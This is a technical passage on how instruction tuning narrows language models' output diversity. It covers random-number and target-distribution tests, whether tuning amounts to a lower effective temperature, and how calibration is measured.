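Even when both models use the same sampler, its settings can change the size of the difference between them. Suppose a base model answers "Heads" with probability 0.6 and its tuned version with probability 0.9. Under plain sampling, their entropies are 0.97 and 0.47 bits, a gap of 0.50. At a temperature of 0.5, the entropies are 0.89 and 0.10 bits, and the gap grows to 0.80. Under greedy decoding, both entropies are zero, so there is no gap.

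In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. Using the same settings makes the checkpoints comparable with one another, but the losses in diversity measured this way may differ under plain sampling.

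Their results also show why the starting checkpoint matters. Two of the Olmo 3 lines go through the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the Think line, whose SFT data came from two reasoning models, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. The Instruct line, which used broader data, had lost 38% after SFT and lost another 23% of the base model's variety during DPO. But Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so it increased variety relative to its starting checkpoint. When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, 93% of the variety remained. Any claim about the effect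 of "tuning" therefore needs to name the stage and the training data.

The prompt is harder to match than the sampling rule. Base models don't reliably follow bare requests, so testers usually give them worked examples or the opening of a document. Tuned models normally receive a chat template, which puts markers between turns. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that the template reduces variety on open-ended tasks, even at high temperatures. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models wrote metaphors about time. Most of the metaphors written with templates compared time to a river or a weaver, while those written without templates also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

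A good solution is to run the tuned model twice, once with the base model's text-completion prompt and once with the chat template, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) does for story writing. Comparing the base and tuned models on the completion prompt isolates the effect of the change in weights, and comparing the tuned model's two runs isolates the effect of the template. In that study, tuning reduced variety, and the template typically reduced it further. A drawback of the completion prompt is that base models often responded to it with repetitive text or with something that wasn't a story.

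### Computing probabilities and counting invalid answers

With short answers and public weights, a tester can avoid sampling altogether. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every integer from 1 to *N* when the prompt asks for a random one. For each way *v* of writing the integer *n*, the calculation multiplies the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops:

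$$P(n) = \sum_{v} \left[\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i})\right] P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

Without the stopping term, the probability of "1" could include answers that continue to "17". The sum includes the number with and without a leading space, because these are usually different tokens with very different probabilities.

Adding *P*(*n*) over all the integers gives the probability of a valid answer. In Ansari's data, the base version of Mistral-7B has the lowest total variation distance from a uniform distribution over 1 to 30, at 0.061. But only 2.7% of its probability goes to a bare valid integer, so that distance describes a rare kind of reply. Ansari excludes any model that puts less than 10% of its probability on valid answers. Of the remaining models, the base version of OLMo-2-7B is closest to uniform, with a distance of 0.063 and 99.5% of its probability on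 valid answers.

Ansari compared 15 base models with their tuned versions at temperature 1 without truncation. In all 15 pairs, the tuned version was further from a uniform distribution, which agrees with West and Potts's earlier results from sampling. The increase in distance ranged from 0.115 for SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.831 for Gemma-3-4b, whose tuned version gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. Adding a top-p of 0.95 increased the distance by a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082, so truncation could not have produced the large differences.

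The pairs did not converge on one number. The probability of 17 rose with tuning in ten pairs and fell in five. But the tuned models almost never chose the two ends of the range, which the base models already chose less often than other numbers. Unlike the base models, they also avoided multiples of ten.

Ansari started the tuned models' replies with "Answer: " so that a number would come next, and gave the base models two worked examples. This fixes the position of the answer, but the prompts still differ. No model had more than 8 billion parameters, and the main results come from one prompt. Eight of the 15 pairs belong to the Qwen family, so the pairs are not 15 independent confirmations.

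### GPT-4o and requested distributions

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models can return answers at requested frequencies. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents and treat each reply as a random draw from what such a person might answer. Jang and colleagues doubted that the replies behave like random draws. They mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, calling it 200 times per prompt with temperature and top-p both set to 1.

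| Requested distribution | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time |
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first in 98% of calls |
| 1 and 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The first every time |
| 1 to 5, evenly | One number in 94% of calls |

When the researchers swapped the first pair of percentages, so that B had 70%, the model returned B in all 200 calls. The instruction clearly affected the answer, but the model used it to pick a single answer rather than to vary its answers in the stated proportions.

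Prompts with no stated percentages gave similar results. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls and produced only 15 different numbers, whereas a true random generator would produce about 87 in 200 draws. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model returned 37 in 52% of calls. For a number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls. Results also varied with wording, as one coin-flip prompt gave heads in 85% of calls, while another, from a different part of the study, gave one side in about 97%.

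Jang and colleagues then used the token probabilities to measure how strongly the model favoured its top answer. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a 70-to-30 split needs a gap of 0.85. GPT-4o's gap was 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Sampling would need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70-to-30 split from that gap, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Without the instruction about percentages, the gap was 6.50, so asking for B 30% of the time made B less likely. The gap was 3.75 for the three-way target, 9.21 for the choice between 1 and 5, and more than 16 for the uneven five-way target.

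These gaps rule out the sampler as the cause in GPT-4o, but we can't tell from them what tuning did, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model.

### Three families and one training sequence

Jang and colleagues tested three pairs of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The requested distributions were a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70-to-30 choice and two uneven five-way choices. The table gives the average distance from the requested distribution, and a distance above 0.20 counts as a failure.

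| Family | Base, mean distance | Tuned, mean distance | Base failures | Tuned failures | Means with a second seed (base, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.21, 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.16, 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.22, 0.54 |

With 200 calls, a perfect sampler would show a distance of about 0.03 on the fair coin and 0.06 on the even choice from 1 to 5 by chance alone. Tuning worsened a weakness the base models already had, since they are further off than that on most targets and all three fail both uneven five-way distributions.

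Tuning did not increase the distance on every target. On the 70-to-30 choice, Llama's base model had a distance of 0.15 and its tuned version only 0.02, which is as good as a perfect sampler. Someone who tested Llama only on this target would conclude that tuning had fixed the problem.

Mistral's public description of its tuned model mentions SFT but not RLHF, so the effect doesn't seem to require RLHF. OLMo-2's developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The mean distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so these figures don't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would have done alone.

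Jang and colleagues checked whether any further training would have had this effect. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which Qwen's developers made by training the base model on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.540. The number of extra tokens can't account for that difference.

### Changing only the weights

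The base models saw three worked examples before the question, while the tuned models saw none and used their chat templates. Both the weights and the prompt changed, so either could have contributed to the gap between the families. The third step of the protocol is meant to catch this flaw.

Jang and colleagues removed this problem by treating tuning as a quantity to add. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added a fraction α of the difference back to the base:

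$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 1.25 goes past the tuned model in the same direction. The researchers called every version 200 times per target at temperature 1, using the same three-example prompt. They also recorded the probability of the most likely answer, averaged over the five targets.

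| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT: distance | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo-2: probability of top answer | 0.395 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5, base to tuned: distance | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5: probability of top answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

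This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the effect comes from the weights. The prompt and the sampler are the same in every column, so neither can explain the differences between them. The distance also rises almost steadily as more of the update is applied, and it keeps rising past the released model, which would be odd if chance were responsible. Nobody trained the models at the intermediate values or at 1.25, so they might behave strangely for unrelated reasons, but the comparison between 0 and 1 involves only released models.

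The prompt also mattered for the tuned Qwen model, which had a distance of 0.540 with its chat template and 0.459 with the base model's prompt. The change of prompt therefore seems to account for roughly a quarter of its original gap from the base model. For OLMo-2 after SFT, the two distances were almost the same, 0.321 and 0.317.

A larger distance from the targets doesn't always mean a more deterministic model. On these five targets, a perfect sampler's top answer would have an average probability of 0.46. The tuned Qwen model's top answer averages 0.849, which is far too high. OLMo-2 after SFT averages 0.477, which is about right, yet its distance from the targets is a third larger than the base model's. It may be giving some probability to wrong answers, or it may be too concentrated on some targets and too spread out on others, so that the errors cancel out in the average. The OLMo-2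 result is better evidence that the model can't match the targets than that its distribution is too sharp.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

GPT-4o was much better at describing the distributions. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one draw per call, including prompts that named the bias, showed 20 examples in the right proportions or told the model to reason in steps. The mean distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When the prompt asked for a list of 20 draws or for the probabilities themselves, it fell to 0.03. (With the probabilities, an ordinary computer program made the draws.)

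One step-by-step prompt failed because it required a random number, which GPT-4o could not supply. The model had to choose a number between 0 and 1 and use it to look up the answer. For the 70-to-30 target, any number below 0.7 meant A. In 200 calls, the model's numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, and it answered A every time. On two of the other targets, most answers did not match the number the model had just written.

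The lists succeeded because they were not really random draws. For each target, ten separate lists had nearly the same order, and the coin lists tended to alternate heads and tails. With one item per list, the distances rose back to between 0.30 and 0.60. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that writing a sequence with the right proportions is easier than producing one unpredictable answer. The base version of Llama could also write such lists, with distances from 0.01 to 0.17, so this ability existed before tuning. The gap between describing and sampling is not evidence of an aversion to randomness, since no prompt offered a non-random alternative.

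The same gap appears with real survey questions. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of people and asked it to answer 100 Pew Research Center survey questions as those people. In a smaller test of 100 person-question pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 of the pairs. Across the 100 questions, its combined answers had a mean distance of 0.46 from those of Pew's respondents, and using descriptions of the actual respondents didn't help. Asking once for the whole distribution of answers reduced the distance to 0.22.

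Decoding settings had little effect on the distance. On 13 of the questions, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 lowered it from 0.49 to 0.46, and changing top-p between 0.5 and 1 moved it by about 0.01. Changing the order of the options and the phrasing of the question between calls lowered it more, from 0.46 to 0.36 across all 100 questions. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. A model that gives a hundred identical answers to one fixed prompt can therefore still give different answers when the question is rephrased.

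The paper's general claim that tuned models "collapse to a single output" is too strong for its own data. When the researchers asked four open tuned models to name the most important problem facing the country, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers had an entropy of 6.9 bits, close to the maximum of 7.6 for 200 replies. At the other extreme, Qwen3-8B's answers to a question about its simulated respondent's city had an entropy of 0.5 bits.

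GPT-4o is also an old model, from 2024. Jang and colleagues repeated the random-integer test on five others, most of them newer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls, Gemini 3 Flash returned 42 in 91%, and DeepSeek's chat model returned its most common number, 1, in 33%. GPT-5.4 used 59 different numbers, and its most common, 73, appeared in only 11% of calls. That is still less even than a true random generator, whose most common number would appear in about 3% of 200 draws. The study didn't include matching base models for these five, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 comes from tuning.

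## Testing whether tuning only lowered the effective temperature

Comparing a tuned model with its base model under a fixed sampler can show that tuning concentrated the probabilities, but not how. Tuning might change which answers the model favours, or it might keep the base model's preferences and strengthen them all, as a lower temperature does. In the post for Conjecture, janus recalls people asking whether text-davinci-002's behaviour was "just an effective temperature decrease".

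A commenter under the post argued that much of what janus saw might also appear if tuning had simply scaled up all the logits, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. They argued that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to give its temperature-zero answer wherever possible, because that answer is the most likely to be correct. The commenter accepted that tuning does something a little more sophisticated, since tuned models avoid some of the faults of text produced by greedy decoding.

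If tuning only scaled the logits, anyone could undo its effect by raising the sampling temperature. The claim that tuned models can't randomise would then mean only that their default temperature is too low.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Let *z*<sub>base</sub>(*v* | *c*) be the base model's logit for token *v* after the text *c*. The hypothesis is that

$$z_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid c) = \kappa\, z_{\text{base}}(v \mid c) + a(c)$$

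where κ is a number above 1 that is the same for every token and every context. The term *a*(*c*) is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the softmax. The effective temperature, at which the base model would reproduce its tuned version, is 1/κ. For any two tokens *u* and *v*,

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(u \mid c)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid c)} = \kappa\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{base}}(u \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid c)}$$

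Tuning would therefore never change how the tokens rank by probability, and it would multiply every log-ratio by the same factor. Sampling the tuned model at temperature κ would recover the base model's distribution exactly.

Suppose a base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With κ = 2, the tuned model gives them about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and sampling it at *T* = 2 restores the original values. If the tuned model instead gives them 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, no temperature can explain the change, because the second token is now more likely than the first.

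Tuning can preserve the order of the tokens and still do more than lower the effective temperature. Suppose the tuned probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The log-ratio of the first two tokens has grown by a factor of 5.3, while that of the last two hasn't changed. Raising the temperature to about 4.2 brings the first token back to 0.50, but the others end up at 0.26 and 0.24, so most of the difference between them is gone.

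### Reward adds to log-probabilities

The standard formula for reward-based tuning gives a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Its best solution multiplies the reference model's probability of an answer *y* by *e*<sup>r(y)/β</sup>. In logarithms,

$$\ln \pi^*(y) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

Training adds a term to each log-probability, whereas temperature multiplies them all. The two operations agree only if the reward is itself a linear function of the log-probability. If *r*(*y*) = *s* ln π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) plus a constant, then κ = 1 + *s*/β. This would happen if human raters preferred answers exactly in proportion to how likely, on a log scale, the base model already was to give them. (For longer answers, even this would sharpen the distribution over whole texts, which differs from lowering the temperature at each token.)

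Raters may well like familiar phrasing, so part of the reward could favour answers that the base model already gives often. But developers also reward answers that it seldom gives. The same commenter said that when text-davinci-002 is 80% confident that a claim is true, it is meant to answer "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" in 80% of replies and "No" in the rest. If the base model mostly answered "Yes", tuning has to make "Probably" more likely than "Yes".

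janus also relays an extreme case from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI. Researchers there accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its continuations of any prompt ended up describing a wedding party. The story is second-hand and OpenAI apparently didn't study it further. If it is accurate, lowering the base model's temperature couldn't have had this effect, because most stories don't lead most naturally to a wedding.

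### The temperature that a target requires

A tester can calculate what temperature would give two options a requested ratio. Let Δ be the gap between their logits at temperature one, and let *R* be the requested ratio of their probabilities. Dividing the gap by *T* has to leave ln *R*, so

$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\ln R}$$

For a 70-to-30 split, ln *R* is 0.85, so a gap of 14 nats (units of natural logarithm) requires a temperature of about 16.5. GPT-4o required about 17 because its gap was slightly larger.

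An even split has ln *R* = 0, so no finite temperature can produce it unless the gap is already zero. If the model favours the option that should be rarer, the formula gives a negative temperature. That would reverse the order of all the tokens, and ordinary samplers don't allow it.

The formula also shows whether one temperature could fix several prompts. GPT-4o's gap on the 50-30-20 target was 3.75. If that is the gap between its first two options, the right ratio between them requires a temperature of about 7.3, far below the 17 required for the 70-to-30 target. No single temperature therefore fixes both prompts. The required temperatures would match if the base model had represented both targets correctly and tuning had multiplied its logits by one factor. The mismatch doesn't establish what tuning did, because GPT-4o's base model isn't public and may have had the targets wrong.

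High temperatures also shift probability to invalid tokens, which far outnumber the valid answers. Suppose the top token competes with 100,000 nonsense tokens, each with one ten-billionth of its probability. The nonsense tokens have a combined probability of 0.001% at *T* = 1, which rises to 0.7% at *T* = 1.4, 35% at *T* = 1.9 and more than 99.99% at *T* = 17. A tester can avoid this by rescaling only the logits of the valid answers and ignoring the rest, but a request such as "write a story" has no list of valid answers.

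### janus's temperature sweep

janus tried higher temperatures on the question about whether bugs are real. At 1.4 there was little change. At 1.9 the replies soon turned into word salad, but until a nonsense token derailed them, they still followed the template in which there is no universal answer. The arithmetic above produces the same pattern, with a fairly sudden switch from hardly any nonsense to a great deal.

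Mattei and Loureiro derive a formula that helps explain the weak effect at 1.4. With temperature written as its inverse, β = 1/*T* (a different β from the one in the reward formula), the entropy *H* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\operatorname{Var}(z)$$

Here Var(*z*) is the variance of the logits when tokens are drawn from the distribution at that temperature. When one token has almost all the probability, nearly every draw has the same logit, so the variance is close to zero and a modest change in temperature does little. Janus's replies did change at a temperature of 1.9, though not in a useful way. Gwern's page *mode collapse* therefore goes too far when it calls temperature useless after instruction tuning on the grounds that the outputs are the same at all temperatures.

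janus looked at the most likely alternatives at each position and found that most were still reasonable words, even where their probabilities were near zero. The information about plausible alternatives had therefore survived. Removing the dominant token and rescaling the others might recover it in some places, but this fails where one token ought to dominate, such as the second half of a word.

The random-number prompts test the order of the tokens more directly. Scaling alone can't change that order, for example by moving 97 above 42. According to janus, text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's, except that both often had 42 at the top. Although davinci isn't the right base model, janus found that the probable one, code-davinci-002, usually ranked the numbers much as davinci did, and that its ranking also seemed unrelated to text-davinci-002's.

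This evidence is weaker than it looks because janus judged the rankings from plots and gave no correlation. The base distributions were also nearly flat, so very small changes to the logits could reorder the numbers. But a nearly flat distribution is also a problem for the hypothesis. If 42 had twice the probability of each of the other 100 numbers, raising it to 50% would require κ = 6.6. Because κ must be the same in every context, tuning would then turn all other two-to-one preferences into about 99 to 1.

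janus's imitation Python session suggests that the factor does vary. text-davinci-002's numbers there, though fairly even, were less even than code-davinci-002's. Compared with the more likely base model, tuning had still sharpened the distribution, though apparently far less than on the plain question.

text-davinci-002 also kept returning to the same endings after edits, and janus hadn't found such endings in the base model even at low temperatures. Cooling the base model is the right comparison, since the hypothesis claims that a cooled base model and a tuned model are the same. However, janus gives no count of how many prompts this covered.

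### Llama-3.1 and four ways of tuning it

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares Meta's Llama-3.1 base model with four tuned versions, each at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One is Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The other three come from Tulu 3, an openly published recipe. Of these, one uses SFT, one uses DPO, and one uses the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

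They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. All four tuned versions strongly favoured 7. Llama-Instruct was the least even of the four, giving 7 most of the time, and the SFT version was the most even. The tuned models' chi-squared values, which add up squared differences from equal counts, were roughly ten or more times those of the base models. The 70-billion-parameter models, including the base model, were less even than the smaller ones.

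The base models' most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin. This fits the scaling hypothesis, which predicts that tuning makes the base model's most common answer even more common. West and Potts also suggest that the bias may start in the base model and grow with tuning.

In lists of ten numbers, however, three of the four tuned models at 70 billion parameters had more even overall counts than the base model, with chi-squared values of 18.3 to 22.9 compared with 29.2. But the tuned models achieved this mostly by not repeating numbers. Their lists most often had no repeats, while lists from the base models and a true random generator most often had three. A true random generator would produce ten different numbers only about once in 650 lists.

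A lower effective temperature doesn't easily explain why the tuned model avoids repeats. A cooled base model would avoid them only if it already ranked used numbers below unused ones, but the base model's repeat counts were close to those of a true random generator. The counts can't rule out a very slight bias against used numbers that tuning then magnified.

West and Potts also had the models play two games in which a predictable player loses. For rock-paper-scissors, they sampled 500 games of ten rounds each at temperature one with no truncation. A computer opponent found the model's most likely move from its next-token probabilities, then played the move that beats it. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

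| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Tulu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

The base model scored highest in every column but was still well short of a player that chooses its moves with equal probability. The SFT version came within 7 points of the base model at rock-paper-scissors but trailed it by at least about 45 points at hide-and-seek. Lower scores alone don't count against the scaling hypothesis, because sharpening any uneven distribution over moves makes a player easier to beat.

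A further analysis of rock-paper-scissors is harder to reconcile with the idea that tuning only lowered the effective temperature. West and Potts measured the probability of each model's most likely move in every round. This probability was usually near 0.5 for the base models and sometimes close to 1 for the larger Llama-Instruct. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models showed no such consistent pattern, and they were slightly less predictable after a tie than after a loss. Multiplying all logits by one factor should magnify the base model's pattern, not create a different one. However, these are averages over games with different histories, so the comparison isn't exact.

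In a small poetry contest, people compared pairs of four-line poems from the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model. Each model supplied five poems on each of four topics, and raters judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. A base-model poem came first for originality on all four topics, for overall preference on one, and for pleasantness on none. Overall preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. These figures are rough, with only 15 poems per topic, but they suggest that rewards based on such preferences would favour a particular kind of poem, which a change in temperature would not do.

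### Matching entropy before comparing models

West and Potts tested whether the base model did better on single numbers only because its distribution was more spread out. They sampled the smaller tuned models at temperatures of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. For each model, they chose the lowest temperature at which next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, and in many cases the entropy was much higher. Even so, every tuned model's valid answers were further from uniform than the base model's.

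This is good evidence against the strict hypothesis. If tuning had only scaled the logits, raising the tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's would have recovered the base distribution, including its even spread of numbers. Raising the temperature further would have made the spread more even still, so the coarse temperature steps can't explain the failure to recover it. The prompts might explain part of the failure, because the tuned models had chat templates and the base model's instructions could differ slightly in wording.

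The test doesn't show that tuning changed how the numbers rank by probability. West and Potts matched entropy over all tokens, including invalid ones, and they explain that raising the temperature moved more probability outside the valid answers. Suppose the base model gives each of the 11 numbers an equal chance, which is 3.46 bits of entropy. At a higher temperature, the tuned model could give 7 a probability of 60% and spread the other 40% evenly over 75 invalid tokens. Its entropy would also be 3.46 bits, but all its valid answers would be 7.

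Matching entropy over the valid answers alone wouldn't help with this target. For *n* valid answers, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a uniform distribution, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, equals log<sub>2</sub> *n* minus the entropy, so two models with the same entropy are equally far from uniform by this measure. The comparison would almost certainly find no difference, even if one model favoured 7 and the other favoured 3. A more informative test would use the log-ratios between valid answers, or a target with uneven probabilities, where it matters which answer is most likely.

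### A temperature sweep against further training

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested whether a temperature setting could give an existing model the randomness a user requests as well as further training could. They used 12 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The paper labels the original models "Base", but they are mostly instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't compare pretraining with tuning.

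The prompts asked for one number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a given mean. Baldelli and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights in two ways. Soft-target training used the correct probability for each possible next token, while hard-target training used numbers drawn at random from the distribution. They trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others, with 36 prompts and 1,000 samples per prompt.

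They then sampled the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, and the trained ones only at 1. The error is roughly the average distance the sampled numbers would have to move to match the target, as a fraction of the target's width. The table shows four of the models. Its "best per prompt" column uses the temperature with the lowest error for each prompt, selected after the results were known.

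| Model | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 3 | Best per prompt | Soft-target, *T* = 1 | Hard-target, *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.350 | 0.322 | 0.262 | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.229 | 0.209 | 0.133 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.272 | 0.247 | 0.201 | 0.260 | 0.178 | 0.135 | 0.156 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.286 | 0.635 | 440,000 | 1.470 | 0.190 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

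Raising the temperature helped some models a little. But at *T* = 3 no model gave valid numbers in more than 30% of its replies, and at *T* = 5 almost no replies were valid. The enormous error for GPT-OSS-20B comes from a weakness in the measure. A Poisson distribution has no upper limit, so a reply with dozens of digits counts as valid, and one such reply can outweigh all the others.

Even the best temperature for each prompt did worse than both kinds of training on 10 of the 12 models. The exceptions were the two smallest Qwen and Gemma models. For Qwen3-14B, the uncertainty ranges overlap. The best-temperature column also takes a median over prompts, while the training columns take a median over families, so small differences between them mean little. The best temperature, chosen in hindsight without considering how many replies were valid, was most often *T* = 3.

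The sweep is strong evidence that users cannot get the requested randomness back by raising the temperature. It is weaker evidence about what the original tuning did, because the pretrained versions of these models may never have matched these distributions. Jang and colleagues found that base models also failed on uneven targets.

The training seems to have done more than flatten the probabilities. Baldelli and colleagues also tried an older method that trained only on even choices among listed answers. On three of four models, it left next-token probabilities more than five times as far from the targets as soft-target training did, despite using about seven times as many training steps. Soft-target training also preserved or improved the prediction of ordinary text in 11 of 12 models, which Baldelli and colleagues take as further evidence against simple flattening. This is less convincing,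 because flattening an overconfident model can also improve its predictions.

Soft-target training also affected answers that weren't numbers. When asked for such things as a random city or animal, Qwen3-14B gave different answers in 49% of its replies after training, up from 11%. The share rose for nine of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, but fell for Qwen3-0.6B and both Llama models. On 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 62% to 2% after the same training, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 86% to 90%. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on very short answers may discourage the longer reasoning these problems need.

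### How much of a change one temperature can explain

The hypothesis that tuning only lowered the temperature is easy to reject, since one clear change in how the model ranks tokens is enough. A more useful test measures how much of the difference between two models a temperature accounts for. Mattei and Loureiro provide a benchmark for this. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the closest to the original model in KL divergence is the original at some temperature, provided the original has a single top token and gives every token some probability. The result doesn't hold for every other measure of distance.

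Let *b* be the base distribution, *t* the tuned one, and *b*<sub>T</sub> the base distribution at the temperature *T* where its entropy equals that of *t*. Write *D*(*q* ‖ *p*) for the KL divergence of *q* from *p*. Since *t* and *b*<sub>T</sub> have the same entropy, and the logarithm of *b*<sub>T</sub> is the logarithm of *b* divided by *T*, plus a constant, a little algebra gives

$$D(t \,\|\, b) = D(b_T \,\|\, b) + T\, D(t \,\|\, b_T)$$

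The first term on the right is the part of the change that temperature accounts for, and the second is the remainder.

If the base probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the tuned ones are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the matching temperature is 0.27, and temperature explains 41% of the total divergence of 0.94 bits. If the tuned probabilities are instead 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, temperature explains 99% of the divergence, because the most probable option stayed the same. Cooling the base model could therefore imitate a tuned model almost perfectly on one prompt and poorly on another. Testers should report both the explained share and the matching temperature for each prompt, since the hypothesis holds only if the share is high and the temperature is the same on every prompt.

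Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature is the only linear change to the logits that never alters the top token. So if tuning applies a fixed linear correction to the base model's logits, and that correction is not just a temperature, it must change the top token for some logits. Agreement on the top token over a few hundred prompts doesn't establish that the correction is a temperature, because those prompts may not produce such logits, and real tuning need not be linear.

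The comparison has to be made prompt by prompt, because pooling replies can reverse the effect of temperature. Mattei and Loureiro show that a higher temperature makes the distribution for a single prompt more even by practically any reasonable measure, but this need not hold for averages across prompts. Suppose a model answers heads with probability 0.9 to one coin-flip prompt and 0.4 to another. Under plain sampling, 65% of the pooled replies are heads. Under greedy decoding, the model always answers heads to the first prompt and tails to the second, so exactly half of the pooled replies are heads, as with a fair coin.

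## Checking calibration at temperature one

Besides comparing a tuned model's probabilities with those of a cooled base model, a tester can compare them with the facts. A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. A model that puts 99% on one answer is justified if 99% of such answers are right, and overconfident if fewer are.

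### Sorting single-token answers by confidence

Calibration is easiest to check on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token, the letter. The tester takes the highest letter probability as the model's confidence. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), which tests corrections for two tuned chat models, rescales the probabilities over the valid letters, excluding other tokens. The tester then groups questions with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten groups of equal size and average the absolute gaps to get the expected calibration error.

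Suppose a model answers 1,000 true-or-false questions in five groups of 200, and gives its preferred answer the same probability on every question in a group. The table shows that probability for each group at three temperatures.

| Accuracy | Confidence, *T* = 1 | Confidence, *T* = 0.5 | Confidence, *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 64% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 76% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
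| 85% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 94% | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.81 |
| Calibration error | 0.008 | 0.098 | 0.099 |

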